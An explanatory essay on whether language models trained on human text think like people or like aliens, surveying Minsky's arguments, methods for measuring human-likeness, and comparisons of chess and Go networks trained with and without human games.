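# Whether Training on Human Data Makes AI Cognition Human-like or Alien

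## The question, and how trained models differ from extraterrestrials

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a piece of text by training on an enormous body of mostly human writing. The most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are language models or grew out of them. Researchers disagree about how human-like these systems' cognition is, meaning the internal processing that turns a question into an answer. Some compare advanced AI with an extraterrestrial intelligence. Others reply that today's models learned from text, images and judgements that people produced, which no extraterrestrial could have done. The disagreement matters for alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct what its developers and society intend. People mostly predict what another mind will do from their experience of other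 people. If an AI system is alien, meaning that it differs from people in ways this experience would not lead anyone to expect, those predictions will fail, possibly without warning.

The comparison between AI and aliens reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and then appeared on ABC News' Sunday programme (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). According to Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»* (2026), Coxon thought it apt to compare creating superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to summoning an alien species. The idea of a mind that people do not fully understand frightened him even when he had no particular disaster in mind. A month later, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the *Guardian* that humans are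 creating "alien beings" (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon said he had spent the previous three years on pretraining research. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from human text, so he can hardly have overlooked the human data when he made his remark. Perhaps he thinks the data make little difference, or perhaps he had in mind future systems that will learn mostly by other means, but either view needs an argument.

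AI researchers have compared artificial and extraterrestrial minds for more than fifty years, at first to learn about extraterrestrials. In *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) observed that the prospects for interstellar communication depend on the kind of intellect at the other end. He suggested that AI research might contribute to the subject because it studied intellectual mechanisms as independently as it could of how humans carry them out.

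### What each shares with people

An extraterrestrial able to send a radio signal would live under the same physics as people, and natural selection would probably have shaped its ancestors too, but it would know nothing of human culture. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on more human writing than any person could read, but it has no evolutionary history, no childhood and usually no body.

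| | Extraterrestrial | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural selection, probably, on another planet | Engineers' design, then automatic adjustment of billions of numbers |
| Learning material | Its own surroundings and its own culture | Billions of pages of human writing, then human ratings and set tasks |
| Body | Some body to feed and protect | Usually none |
| Hardware | Unknown, perhaps living tissue | Digital chips |
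| Language | Its own, if it has one | Human languages |

In the essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* (lightly revised in April 2026), the philosopher Robert Long lists several differences between people and language models. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, and they usually lack bodies. They exist in separate episodes that an operator can pause and restart, while people live through continuous time. An operator can also run copies of a model in parallel. Finally, language models learned language first, so any experiences they might have would have to build on it, whereas a person can feel pain or see red without having words for either.

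An extraterrestrial that evolved, has a body, lives one continuous life, cannot run a thousand copies of itself and felt things before it could name them resembles humans on every item in the same list. (A civilisation that had moved its minds onto computers would not, but that is a more specific assumption.) Calling a language model "alien" therefore obscures both how much it has absorbed from people and the ways in which it is probably less like them than an extraterrestrial would be.

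The computer scientist François Fleuret nonetheless recommends thinking of language models as extraterrestrials. In *Strange Minds*, Fleuret (2023) argues that their behaviour looks familiar but their origin, structure and relation to reality are entirely different from ours. His evidence includes two mistakes by GPT-4, then a leading model. He asked it for ways to line up three apples and two oranges with no two identical fruits side by side, and one of its two answers put two apples together. He also asked for the minimum number of times a line must cross two circles, one inside the other, if it passes through a point inside the smaller one. GPT-4 answered two, but the correct answer is four because the line must enter and leave both circles. Fleuret attributes such errors to the models' lack of a physical existence and to a gap in their training data, since writers leave out whatever is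 too obvious to mention.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the particular mistakes matter little now. The explanation has lasted better, because text remains a partial record of what people know. But Fleuret concludes that a reader's knowledge of what humans do or think "has no reason to apply" to language models, which seems too strong. Much human writing is about what humans do and think, so a program that predicts it well must have captured a good deal about both.

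### Would extraterrestrials think like people anyway?

The extraterrestrial comparison also depends on the assumption that a mind with a separate origin would be very unlike ours. But Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and extraterrestrials could converse because both would think in similar ways, though he called his own arguments "very weak".

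Minsky's argument from economy is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and that this forces certain habits on it, such as dividing the world into objects, looking for causes and breaking hard problems into subgoals. In his example, a scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A mind that treated each subset as a separate thing would never meet the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Grouping features into objects makes some combinations predictable. He also expected extraterrestrial languages to have something like nouns, verbs and nested clauses. He expected nested clauses because a thinker that can treat a whole thought as one component of another can reuse the same machinery without limit.

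His other argument, which he named sparseness, is that simple processes tend to arrive at the same ideas because there are few simple ideas. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols under a finite set of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Any other way of counting would need a much more complicated machine, so a search that starts with simple machines would find ordinary counting much earlier.

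It is also hard to change arithmetic only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would make 0 equal to 6, and 4 plus 5 would then equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but nobody could keep track of real things with one. Minsky inferred that an extraterrestrial's arithmetic would be exactly ours, and he suspected that the same is true of ideas about objects, causes and goals.

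An opposing argument starts from the size of the space of possible minds. The philosopher Aaron Sloman urged researchers to study that whole space, of which human minds are one part, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the human part is tiny. A design that takes *n* bits to write down is one of 2ⁿ possible designs of that length, so at 1,000 bits there are far more designs than atoms in the observable universe. A claim about all minds would have to hold for every design that counts as a mind, and experience with the small cluster of human minds gives little support for such a claim.

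Minsky would not have disputed that the space of possible minds is vast. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, which is why his own search did not get very far. The disagreement is about what that size implies. Minds are produced by a search through possible designs, and a search that tries simple designs first may keep finding the same few, however large the space is. The size of the space therefore refutes the claim that all minds must resemble ours, but it does not show that a mind produced by a given search will be strange.

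Minsky conceded that sparseness also has limits. It must fail where things become complicated enough to allow many variations, and it may hold only for the early stages of a mind's development, while survival and control of the physical world are still the main concerns. He also began by assuming that the extraterrestrials would be motivated to cooperate. His argument therefore allows for a being that does arithmetic exactly as people do but wants things no person would want. This possibility worries Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their claim that AI training produces "alien drives" was among the topics of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Soares.

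### How a language model is made

The search that produces a language model is an engineering procedure whose steps are easy to state, but nobody has observed the one that would produce an extraterrestrial mind.

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather a very large body of text and software cuts it into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. The model itself is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. For any stretch of text the calculation yields a probability for every token that might come next. Training software looks up which token really did come next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It then repeats this across the whole body of text. The quantity that the procedure reduces, the loss, is for each token

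loss = −log *p*(actual next token | the tokens before it).

If the text is "the capital of Japan is Tokyo" and the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that word (with natural logarithms) is about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11.

Fleuret stresses that nobody supplies rules of deduction at any point. The trained model nevertheless does more than store remembered sentences. He told GPT-4 that Denise is taller than Louis and Sophie is taller than Denise, then asked how Sophie and Louis compare. GPT-4 correctly replied that Sophie is taller, although this exact puzzle was very unlikely to be in its training text. Fleuret's explanation is that learning a general rule about comparisons was more efficient than memorising individual cases, which is close to Minsky's point about economy.

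Pretraining yields a base model. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, as if the text were an exam. It can continue a scammer's letter as readily as a physicist's lecture.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may come from people's ratings of rival answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With an automatic check, no human judges the steps that led to the result, and a successful method that no person would use scores as well as a familiar one. Human influence on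 what a model learns therefore varies by stage, and "trained on human data" describes pretraining better than post-training.

Even in pretraining, human text shapes a model's outputs directly but its internal computation only indirectly. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the next token, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they calculate them differently.

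None of this justifies dismissing a language model as "just" predicting the next token. Long points out that a system can acquire one capacity while learning to do something else. He adds that the description applies equally well to GPT-2, which wrote fluent but chaotic English, and GPT-5, a competent coding assistant, so it cannot explain why they differ.

### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

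A model can be human-like in some respects and alien in others, and much confusion comes from not specifying which respects are meant. The question arises at three levels, which Fleuret's puzzle about heights can illustrate.

A person and GPT-4 are alike at the level of behaviour because both answer that Sophie is taller. Representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a brain or a model encodes something. A person may picture the three people in a row from short to tall. A model would be human-like at this level if its internal activity also placed Louis, Denise and Sophie in order along a single scale. Mechanism is the sequence of internal steps from question to answer. Someone might link the two comparisons through Denise, or notice that Sophie never appears as the shorter one and Louis never as the taller. Both methods give the right answer here, so we can't tell from the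 answer alone which one was used.

Similar behaviour is generally weak evidence of a similar mechanism. A person can work out what a short computer program will print by going through its lines in their head and keeping track of the values. A computer translates the program into machine instructions and executes those. The two results match because both are correct, and very different methods can reach the one correct answer. Mistakes tend to be more informative, since there are many ways to be wrong.

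Long's essay examines this use of mistakes through two characters, whom he admits he may be making up. The "Sneerer" lists the failings of language models (they invent facts, contradict themselves and report unreliably on their own workings) and concludes that they could not possibly be conscious. The "Defender" answers that humans do all these things too, so the failings show nothing. Long thinks the Sneerer exaggerates the differences and the Defender flattens them. People do confabulate and contradict themselves, but their errors follow different patterns and probably have different causes. Saying that brains are prediction machines too does not help, because brains predict sensations, movements and the state of the body, which are not what a language model learned to predict. Long recommends asking which errors occur and what they reveal. He thinks the reversal curse, in which a model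 that has learned "A is B" cannot produce A when asked about B, suggests a quite different mechanism for storing knowledge.

### Two opposed predictions

On one view, the data determine what a model learns. The structure of human writing reflects how people categorize the world, reason and feel, and any sufficiently powerful learner will recover that structure to predict the writing well. If so, models should resemble people in their internal representations, and perhaps their mechanisms, as well as their behaviour. The resemblance should persist when the network's design changes and fade when developers remove the human data.

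The rival view is that the learning process and the architecture (the layout of the network's calculations) determine what a model learns, while human text determines only which outputs count as correct. On this view, models should resemble people most in the outputs that training scored directly, but not in the internal processes that produce them. Their errors should trace back to design features that have no counterpart in people.

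If an extraterrestrial civilisation trained one of our networks on its own libraries, the model would resemble the extraterrestrials, according to the view that the data matters most. On the rival view, it would work much like GPT or Claude and merely write about other things. Nobody can run that experiment, but developers can vary the data and the network separately on a smaller scale.

Minsky's argument makes any such result harder to interpret. If there are only a few simple ways to count, recognise an object or plan, a model may arrive at the human way without learning it from people. A human-like representation inside a language model is therefore not enough to show that training on human data produced it. Showing this requires a comparison with a system that faced the same problem but never saw the human data.

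## How likeness to human cognition is measured

Comparing a model, a person and a system that never saw human data requires a measure of likeness. The four main measures assess different things, so a model can score well on one and badly on another. None of them measures a mechanism directly.

### Imitation in conversation

The most famous test is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for five-minute games. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually writes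 fewer than five words and does not know much about the world. Without a character to play, it was taken for the human in 36% of games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was taken for the human in 23%.

A page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters, so the score is weak evidence about the underlying network. Besides, a perfect copy of a person would be picked as the human in only half of its games. GPT-4.5 was picked in 73%, so it must have fit the interrogators' idea of a human better than the real humans did. That idea was sometimes odd. One interrogator picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

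Jones and Bergen respond to the suspicion that GPT-4.5 relied on simple tricks by noting that it had to seem more human than a real person in every game. That is a good reason to think the test is hard. But interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The results therefore show that GPT-4.5 could seem human in a short chat, without showing how it produced its replies.

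### The probability of a human response

Another approach does without judges. Researchers give a language model the transcript of a psychology experiment up to the moment when a participant responds, and read off the probability that the model gives to what the participant actually did. The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over *N* responses:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(human response | transcript so far).

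This score is the pretraining loss computed on experimental responses instead of running text, and a lower score means a closer match. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced a language model trained further on human choices, sums the loss over all the tokens in a response before averaging.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a participant had to press one key for English words and another for invented ones, and wrongly rejected "seaplane". Under the measure, a model that gave this mistake a probability of 0.05 would receive a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, while a model that gave it 0.2 would receive only 1.6. Giving mistakes a high probability everywhere would not work, because it would increase the penalty on all the words that people judge correctly. A model does best when the probability it gives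 to a mistake on each word is close to how often people make one.

Raw NLL values are hard to compare across tasks because random guessing among *k* options gives an NLL of ln *k*. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) therefore reports (ln *k* − NLL) / ln *k*, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With two options and an NLL of 0.50, the score is 0.28.

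A model can also score poorly because it assigns too much probability to its top answers, even if those answers match people's. Binz and colleagues, who apply the measure to Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts, check for this by also counting how often each model's most probable answer matches the human one.

### Shared mistakes

Error consistency asks whether two observers fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. It uses a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa:

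κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Suppose they instead agree on 84 pictures, with 72 that both get right and 12 that both get wrong, compared with the 4 shared errors expected by chance. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

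*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains what κ means when a model and a person are equally accurate. κ would be 0.5 if the model copied the person's answers on half of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues tried the measure on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Consistency averaged 0.33 between people, but was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. They also tested a network modelled on the primate visual system. Its mistakes were no more consistent with people's (also 0.07), but their consistency with ResNet-50's was 0.71.

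The gap has narrowed since. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 filled-in silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with the observers as the observers were with one another. I would not read much into the order of the leaders, because Klein and colleagues calculate that even 400 trials leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed older data, the difference between humans and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not.

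Researchers can also compare mistakes item by item outside vision. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) covers everyday reasoning problems in which changing a single word raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and language models. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, the model Gemma 4 12B correlated with individual participants as strongly as they did with one another.

Kappa has two limitations. It depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog counts as agreeing with a model that mistakes it for a truck. It is also hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If people get 80% of items right, a model gets 95% right, and people also miss every item the model misses, then observed agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.77, and κ is only 0.35. If the model made no mistakes, κ would be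 0. As models improve, harder items are needed for κ to be informative.

### Tables of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares what happens inside a brain and a language model. The two have no parts in common, and nobody knows which of the model's numbers should correspond to which patch of cortex. *Representational geometry* explains that the analysis doesn't require this matching, because it compares the relations between items in one system with the relations between the same items in the other.

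The procedure starts with a set of items, such as words or pictures. Each item produces a pattern of activity in the model, which is a list of numbers, and another in the brain, which a scanner records. For every pair of items, the researcher calculates how similar the two patterns are within the model and, separately, within the brain. This gives one table for each system, and the final score is the correlation between the tables. Ratings of similarity can stand in for brain scans. Here is an invented example with three items:

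| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with the person | | 0.997 | −0.74 |

Model A groups the two animals together, as the person does. Its numbers differ from the person's but rise and fall with them. Model B groups the dog with the car, perhaps because both are common around houses. A real study needs far more than three pairs, because a correlation across so few could easily be luck, but 100 items already give 4,950 pairs.

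A low correlation does not prove that two systems compute different things. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that two simple networks can compute the same function and still have very different tables, unless a further constraint allows only one table for each task. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), activity irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison, although researchers can remove much of it first.

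High correlations can also mislead. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. Several models with different designs, training data and goals scored effectively the same. The paper then added a stricter requirement: a part of a model that resembles one brain region should also resemble each of the other regions as much as that region does. The pattern of resemblance between regions was very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

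### The noise ceiling

No model can predict human data perfectly, because people disagree with one another and brain scanners add noise. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a given dataset, and a model's score is hard to interpret without it.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimate a ceiling for predicting people's choices when they pick the odd one out of three pictures. Thirty people had judged the same 1,000 sets. Avitan and Golan predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other 29 and were right 67.8% of the time, which set the ceiling. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a model that predicts 60% of choices reaches 88% of the ceiling.

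The ceiling depends on how researchers estimate it. Höfling and colleagues use two estimates for brain scans: how well one person's activity matches another's, and how well it matches the average of everyone else's. The average is less noisy, so it sets a higher ceiling. When they used regression to predict brain activity, their best models reached or passed the level of agreement between brains, but the stricter comparison still showed a difference between those models and brains. When a model reaches the ceiling, that measure can't detect any further difference in those data, but another measure might.

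### Different mechanisms with the same score

Errors are better evidence about mechanism than correct answers are, but they are not conclusive. Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse enthusiasts for models such as Centaur of an "ascription fallacy", in which they see human-level behaviour and credit the model with the human process behind it. On one decision task, other language models given only a description of the task predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

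Avitan and Golan measured how often the model that best predicts a set of choices is not the one that produced them. They adjusted 20 vision models to fit 4.5 million human choices, used one adjusted model at a time to generate artificial choices, and then tested which of the 20 predicted those choices best. Even with millions of choices, the best predictor was the true source less than 80% of the time. One reason is that adjusting the models to fit the human data makes them harder to tell apart.

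Even so, random picking would find the true source only 5% of the time, so the method is informative. Da Pelo and colleagues found that several models predict people well, so this test cannot show whether any of them works as people do. To claim a shared mechanism, a researcher has to find a case where the rival mechanisms would produce different behavior, or change something inside the model and see whether its answers change as they should if the claim is true.

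### Experiments that the model has already read

Psychologists publish their experiments, and textbooks and websites discuss the famous ones. A language model may therefore give the typical human answer because its training data included a description of the experiment, much as a psychology student might remember the answer from a textbook.

Because models may have memorized published test items, researchers can write new items or disguise old ones. Predicting each participant's response on each trial also helps, because textbooks report averages, but this fails if the model was trained on raw data posted online. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI research as the subject matter instead. They gave models an AI researcher's earlier papers and asked them to approach that researcher's next topic as he or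 she would. The earlier papers barely changed Llama 3.1's scores compared with giving it no papers, but the researcher's other papers on the new topic raised them. This looks more like borrowing content than adopting someone's way of thinking. I consider the result only suggestive, because another language model did the scoring and the models could have been trained on the published papers.

### Which humans?

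In many studies, "human" means people from a few rich countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues) asked OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey questions 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, similarity to GPT tended to fall as that distance grew (*r* = −0.70).

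The pattern extended beyond opinions to how people group things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. On such sets, GPT answered most like people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Researchers can answer this objection by reporting whom they tested and by testing more varied populations. Psych-201 includes cross-cultural studies. A noise ceiling also applies only to the population that supplied the data.

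Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause of the bias, which would support the view that data determine what a model learns. Their correlations are not enough to establish the cause. A country's likeness to GPT correlated more strongly with national income (0.85) than with the share of people online (0.69), and the people who rate a model's answers in post-training may also have contributed to the bias.

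### Unequal conditions

A test measures performance, which is what a system does on that test. Performance can fall short of competence, which is what the system is able to do, and the shortfall may differ between people and models. People in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues were limited by seeing each picture for only a fifth of a second. Models can also be limited in how they answer. Seven freely available models that answer in words did little or no better than guessing on two of Athreya and Malladi's grouping tasks. Image networks of the kind built into such models did better when the researchers read the grouping from the networks' internal activity, so the information was probably in the models but didn't reach their answers.

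Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave models a similarity task close to one that people had done. They call this a "species-fair" comparison, a term they take from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Matching the tasks helps, but the choice of conditions can still affect the conclusion. Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions resembled people more than base models did, while Binz and colleagues found the opposite. The difference between the two studies' tasks may be enough to explain this, but their prompts also differed. Studdiford and colleagues asked direct questions, which a base model may not treat as something to answer. Binz and colleagues supplied transcripts to continue, which is what pretraining prepares a base model to do.

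Researchers cannot test people and models under perfectly equal conditions, because no person has read what a model has read. They can still give both the same instructions, practice, time and answer format, and try several versions of the test to see whether the result holds. They should also assess likeness separately from ability, since solving a problem by a strange method makes a model less human-like but not less capable.

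### What a convincing test needs

To show that a vision model recognises silhouettes as people do, experimenters would draw new silhouettes that no model could have seen in training, and make them hard enough that people miss about half. Klein and colleagues recommend this difficulty because κ then equals the share of copied answers, whatever the model's accuracy. The experimenters would give people and the model the same instructions, practice and list of possible answers, and report where the people came from. They would then compare which silhouettes people and the model recognised, which they missed and what they mistook those for.

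A close match would establish likeness in behaviour. To test for likeness in representation, the experimenters would compare similarity tables from the model with tables from brain scans, against a noise ceiling. To test for likeness in mechanism, they would alter the activity that looked human-like and check whether the model's answers changed as the human account predicts. Before attributing the likeness to human labels, they would repeat all the tests on a network trained on the same pictures without the labels.

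## Chess and Go programs trained with and without human games

A program can learn chess or Go from records of people's games, or it can start from the rules alone and learn by playing against itself. Researchers can therefore compare learning with and without human data in these games, which nobody can do with language.

### Two Go networks with the same design

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two networks with the same architecture to play Go. For any position, each network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.

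One of the networks belonged to AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random parameters and never saw a human game. In each position of a game against itself, AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search, which tries out possible continuations and uses the network to judge where they lead. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then moved the network towards the search's choices and the game's actual result, which made the next searches stronger. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for each position was

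loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*, and π(*a*) is the search's.

The other network learned from amateur games on an online server. For this network, the researchers set π to 1 for the move the human made, so the second term became −log *p*(human move), which is the pretraining loss with moves in place of tokens. They also gave the first term much less weight.

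After three days of training, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. But the self-play program had become the better player within the first 24 hours of training. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started its training on human games. Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not account for the whole margin.

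AlphaGo Zero, which never saw a human game, chose the same move as a human professional about half the time on a board with 361 points. This overlap weighs against Silver and colleagues' suggestion that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. A network trained on human games matched professionals only about five percentage points more often. Most of the agreement must come from Go itself, since strong players of any kind will find many of the same good moves. The five-point gap may understate the effect of human data, because the human-trained network learned from amateurs and was tested on professionals. It predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games, but the paper gives no self-play figure for those games.

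Some of what AlphaGo Zero discovered was also familiar to human players. After three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. It went on to find corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations they had not known. "Ladders", which are long capturing sequences, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

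### Human mistakes in chess

Mistakes are again the better test, since the game itself rewards good moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine chess networks, all called Maia, to predict a person's next move. Each learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average player on the site was rated about 1525.

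"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" compared Maia with two much stronger chess programs, Leela and Stockfish. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to chess. Stockfish at the time searched through possible sequences of moves and scored positions by rules that human experts had developed.

| Program | Basis of its play | Best match with human moves |
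|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (deepest search tested) | Search and expert rules | 41.1% |
| Leela (strongest version tested) | Self-play | 46.0% |
| Maia (trained on the 1900 band) | Human games | 52.9% |

Training data may not explain all of Maia's lead over Leela in predicting human moves. Maia chooses its moves without a search, and adding a small one lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Comparing the nine versions of Maia isolates the effect of the data better, because they share a design and differ only in whose games they were trained on. Each version was most accurate for players in or near the rating band it was trained on.

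Weakening an engine does not have this effect, and playing badly is apparently not enough to make a program play like a human. Stockfish plays worse when it searches less deeply, but its strongest version still best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Early versions of Leela also play badly, and the weakest one tested never matched more than 26.3% of human moves. Leela matched more human moves as it improved, but no version matched players at one level much better than players at another.

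Maia was better than Leela at predicting human moves of almost every quality, including blunders. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most 5% of the time.

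Later models have improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one network for every skill level and was trained on 169 million games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a set of positions where the original Maia matched 51.6% and Maia-2 52.0%. GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7% on the same positions, but it received the game's earlier moves, which the original Maia and Maia-2 did not. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) reported a model that also takes the players' clocks into account. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was nearly out of time. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 points of the larger gain, so the model had learned something about how people play when they are rushed.

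Monroe and colleagues also trained their architecture on Leela's self-play games. This network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The same design can therefore imitate an amateur well or play at a superhuman level, depending on the games it learns from. Go has a similar pair of networks. *Matilda* (2026) describes one made for the program KataGo specifically to imitate people of a given strength and era.

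### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero faced the same problem as human chess players but never saw their games, so it provides a control that is missing when a human-like representation is found in a language model. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside it with probes, which are simple statistical models used to test whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity.

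Take mobility, a score for how freely a side's pieces can move. The researchers gave AlphaZero 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity of one layer, which is a list of 16,384 numbers. They calculated the mobility score of each position with Stockfish's formula. Then they fitted a weighted sum,

estimated mobility = **w** · **z** + *b*,

where **z** is the layer's activity, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. Finally, they checked the estimates on 30,000 positions that had played no part in the fitting. Accurate estimates would mean that the layer encodes mobility in a form that simple addition can extract.

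The probe has to be simple because the board already determines every such concept. A complicated enough probe could calculate mobility from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board for comparison. They also fitted probes to random numbers, to check that a probe with 16,384 inputs would not appear to succeed when there was nothing to find.

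"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" tested whether the network represented the components of Stockfish's scoring formula and 116 other concepts, including forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Many concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's layers than from the board, so the network had computed something close to them. They developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on the pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Its choice of openings, however, did not follow the history of human play.

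This is good evidence for Minsky's view that different minds working on the same problem will reach some of the same ideas. But researchers can probe only for concepts they think of, and many of the matches were incomplete. A successful probe also shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

### Concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They started with positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart (a large gap at that level), disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction **v** in the network's activity, with as few nonzero components as possible, such that

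**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and **z**⁻ is the activity along a rejected one. Such a direction may represent whatever the chosen plan achieved. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they used example positions to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, and kept the candidate only if that version then did better on new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only those that patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from top-level human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

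Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and tried again. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the king's side, but AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that could be taught, so the result doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero encodes.

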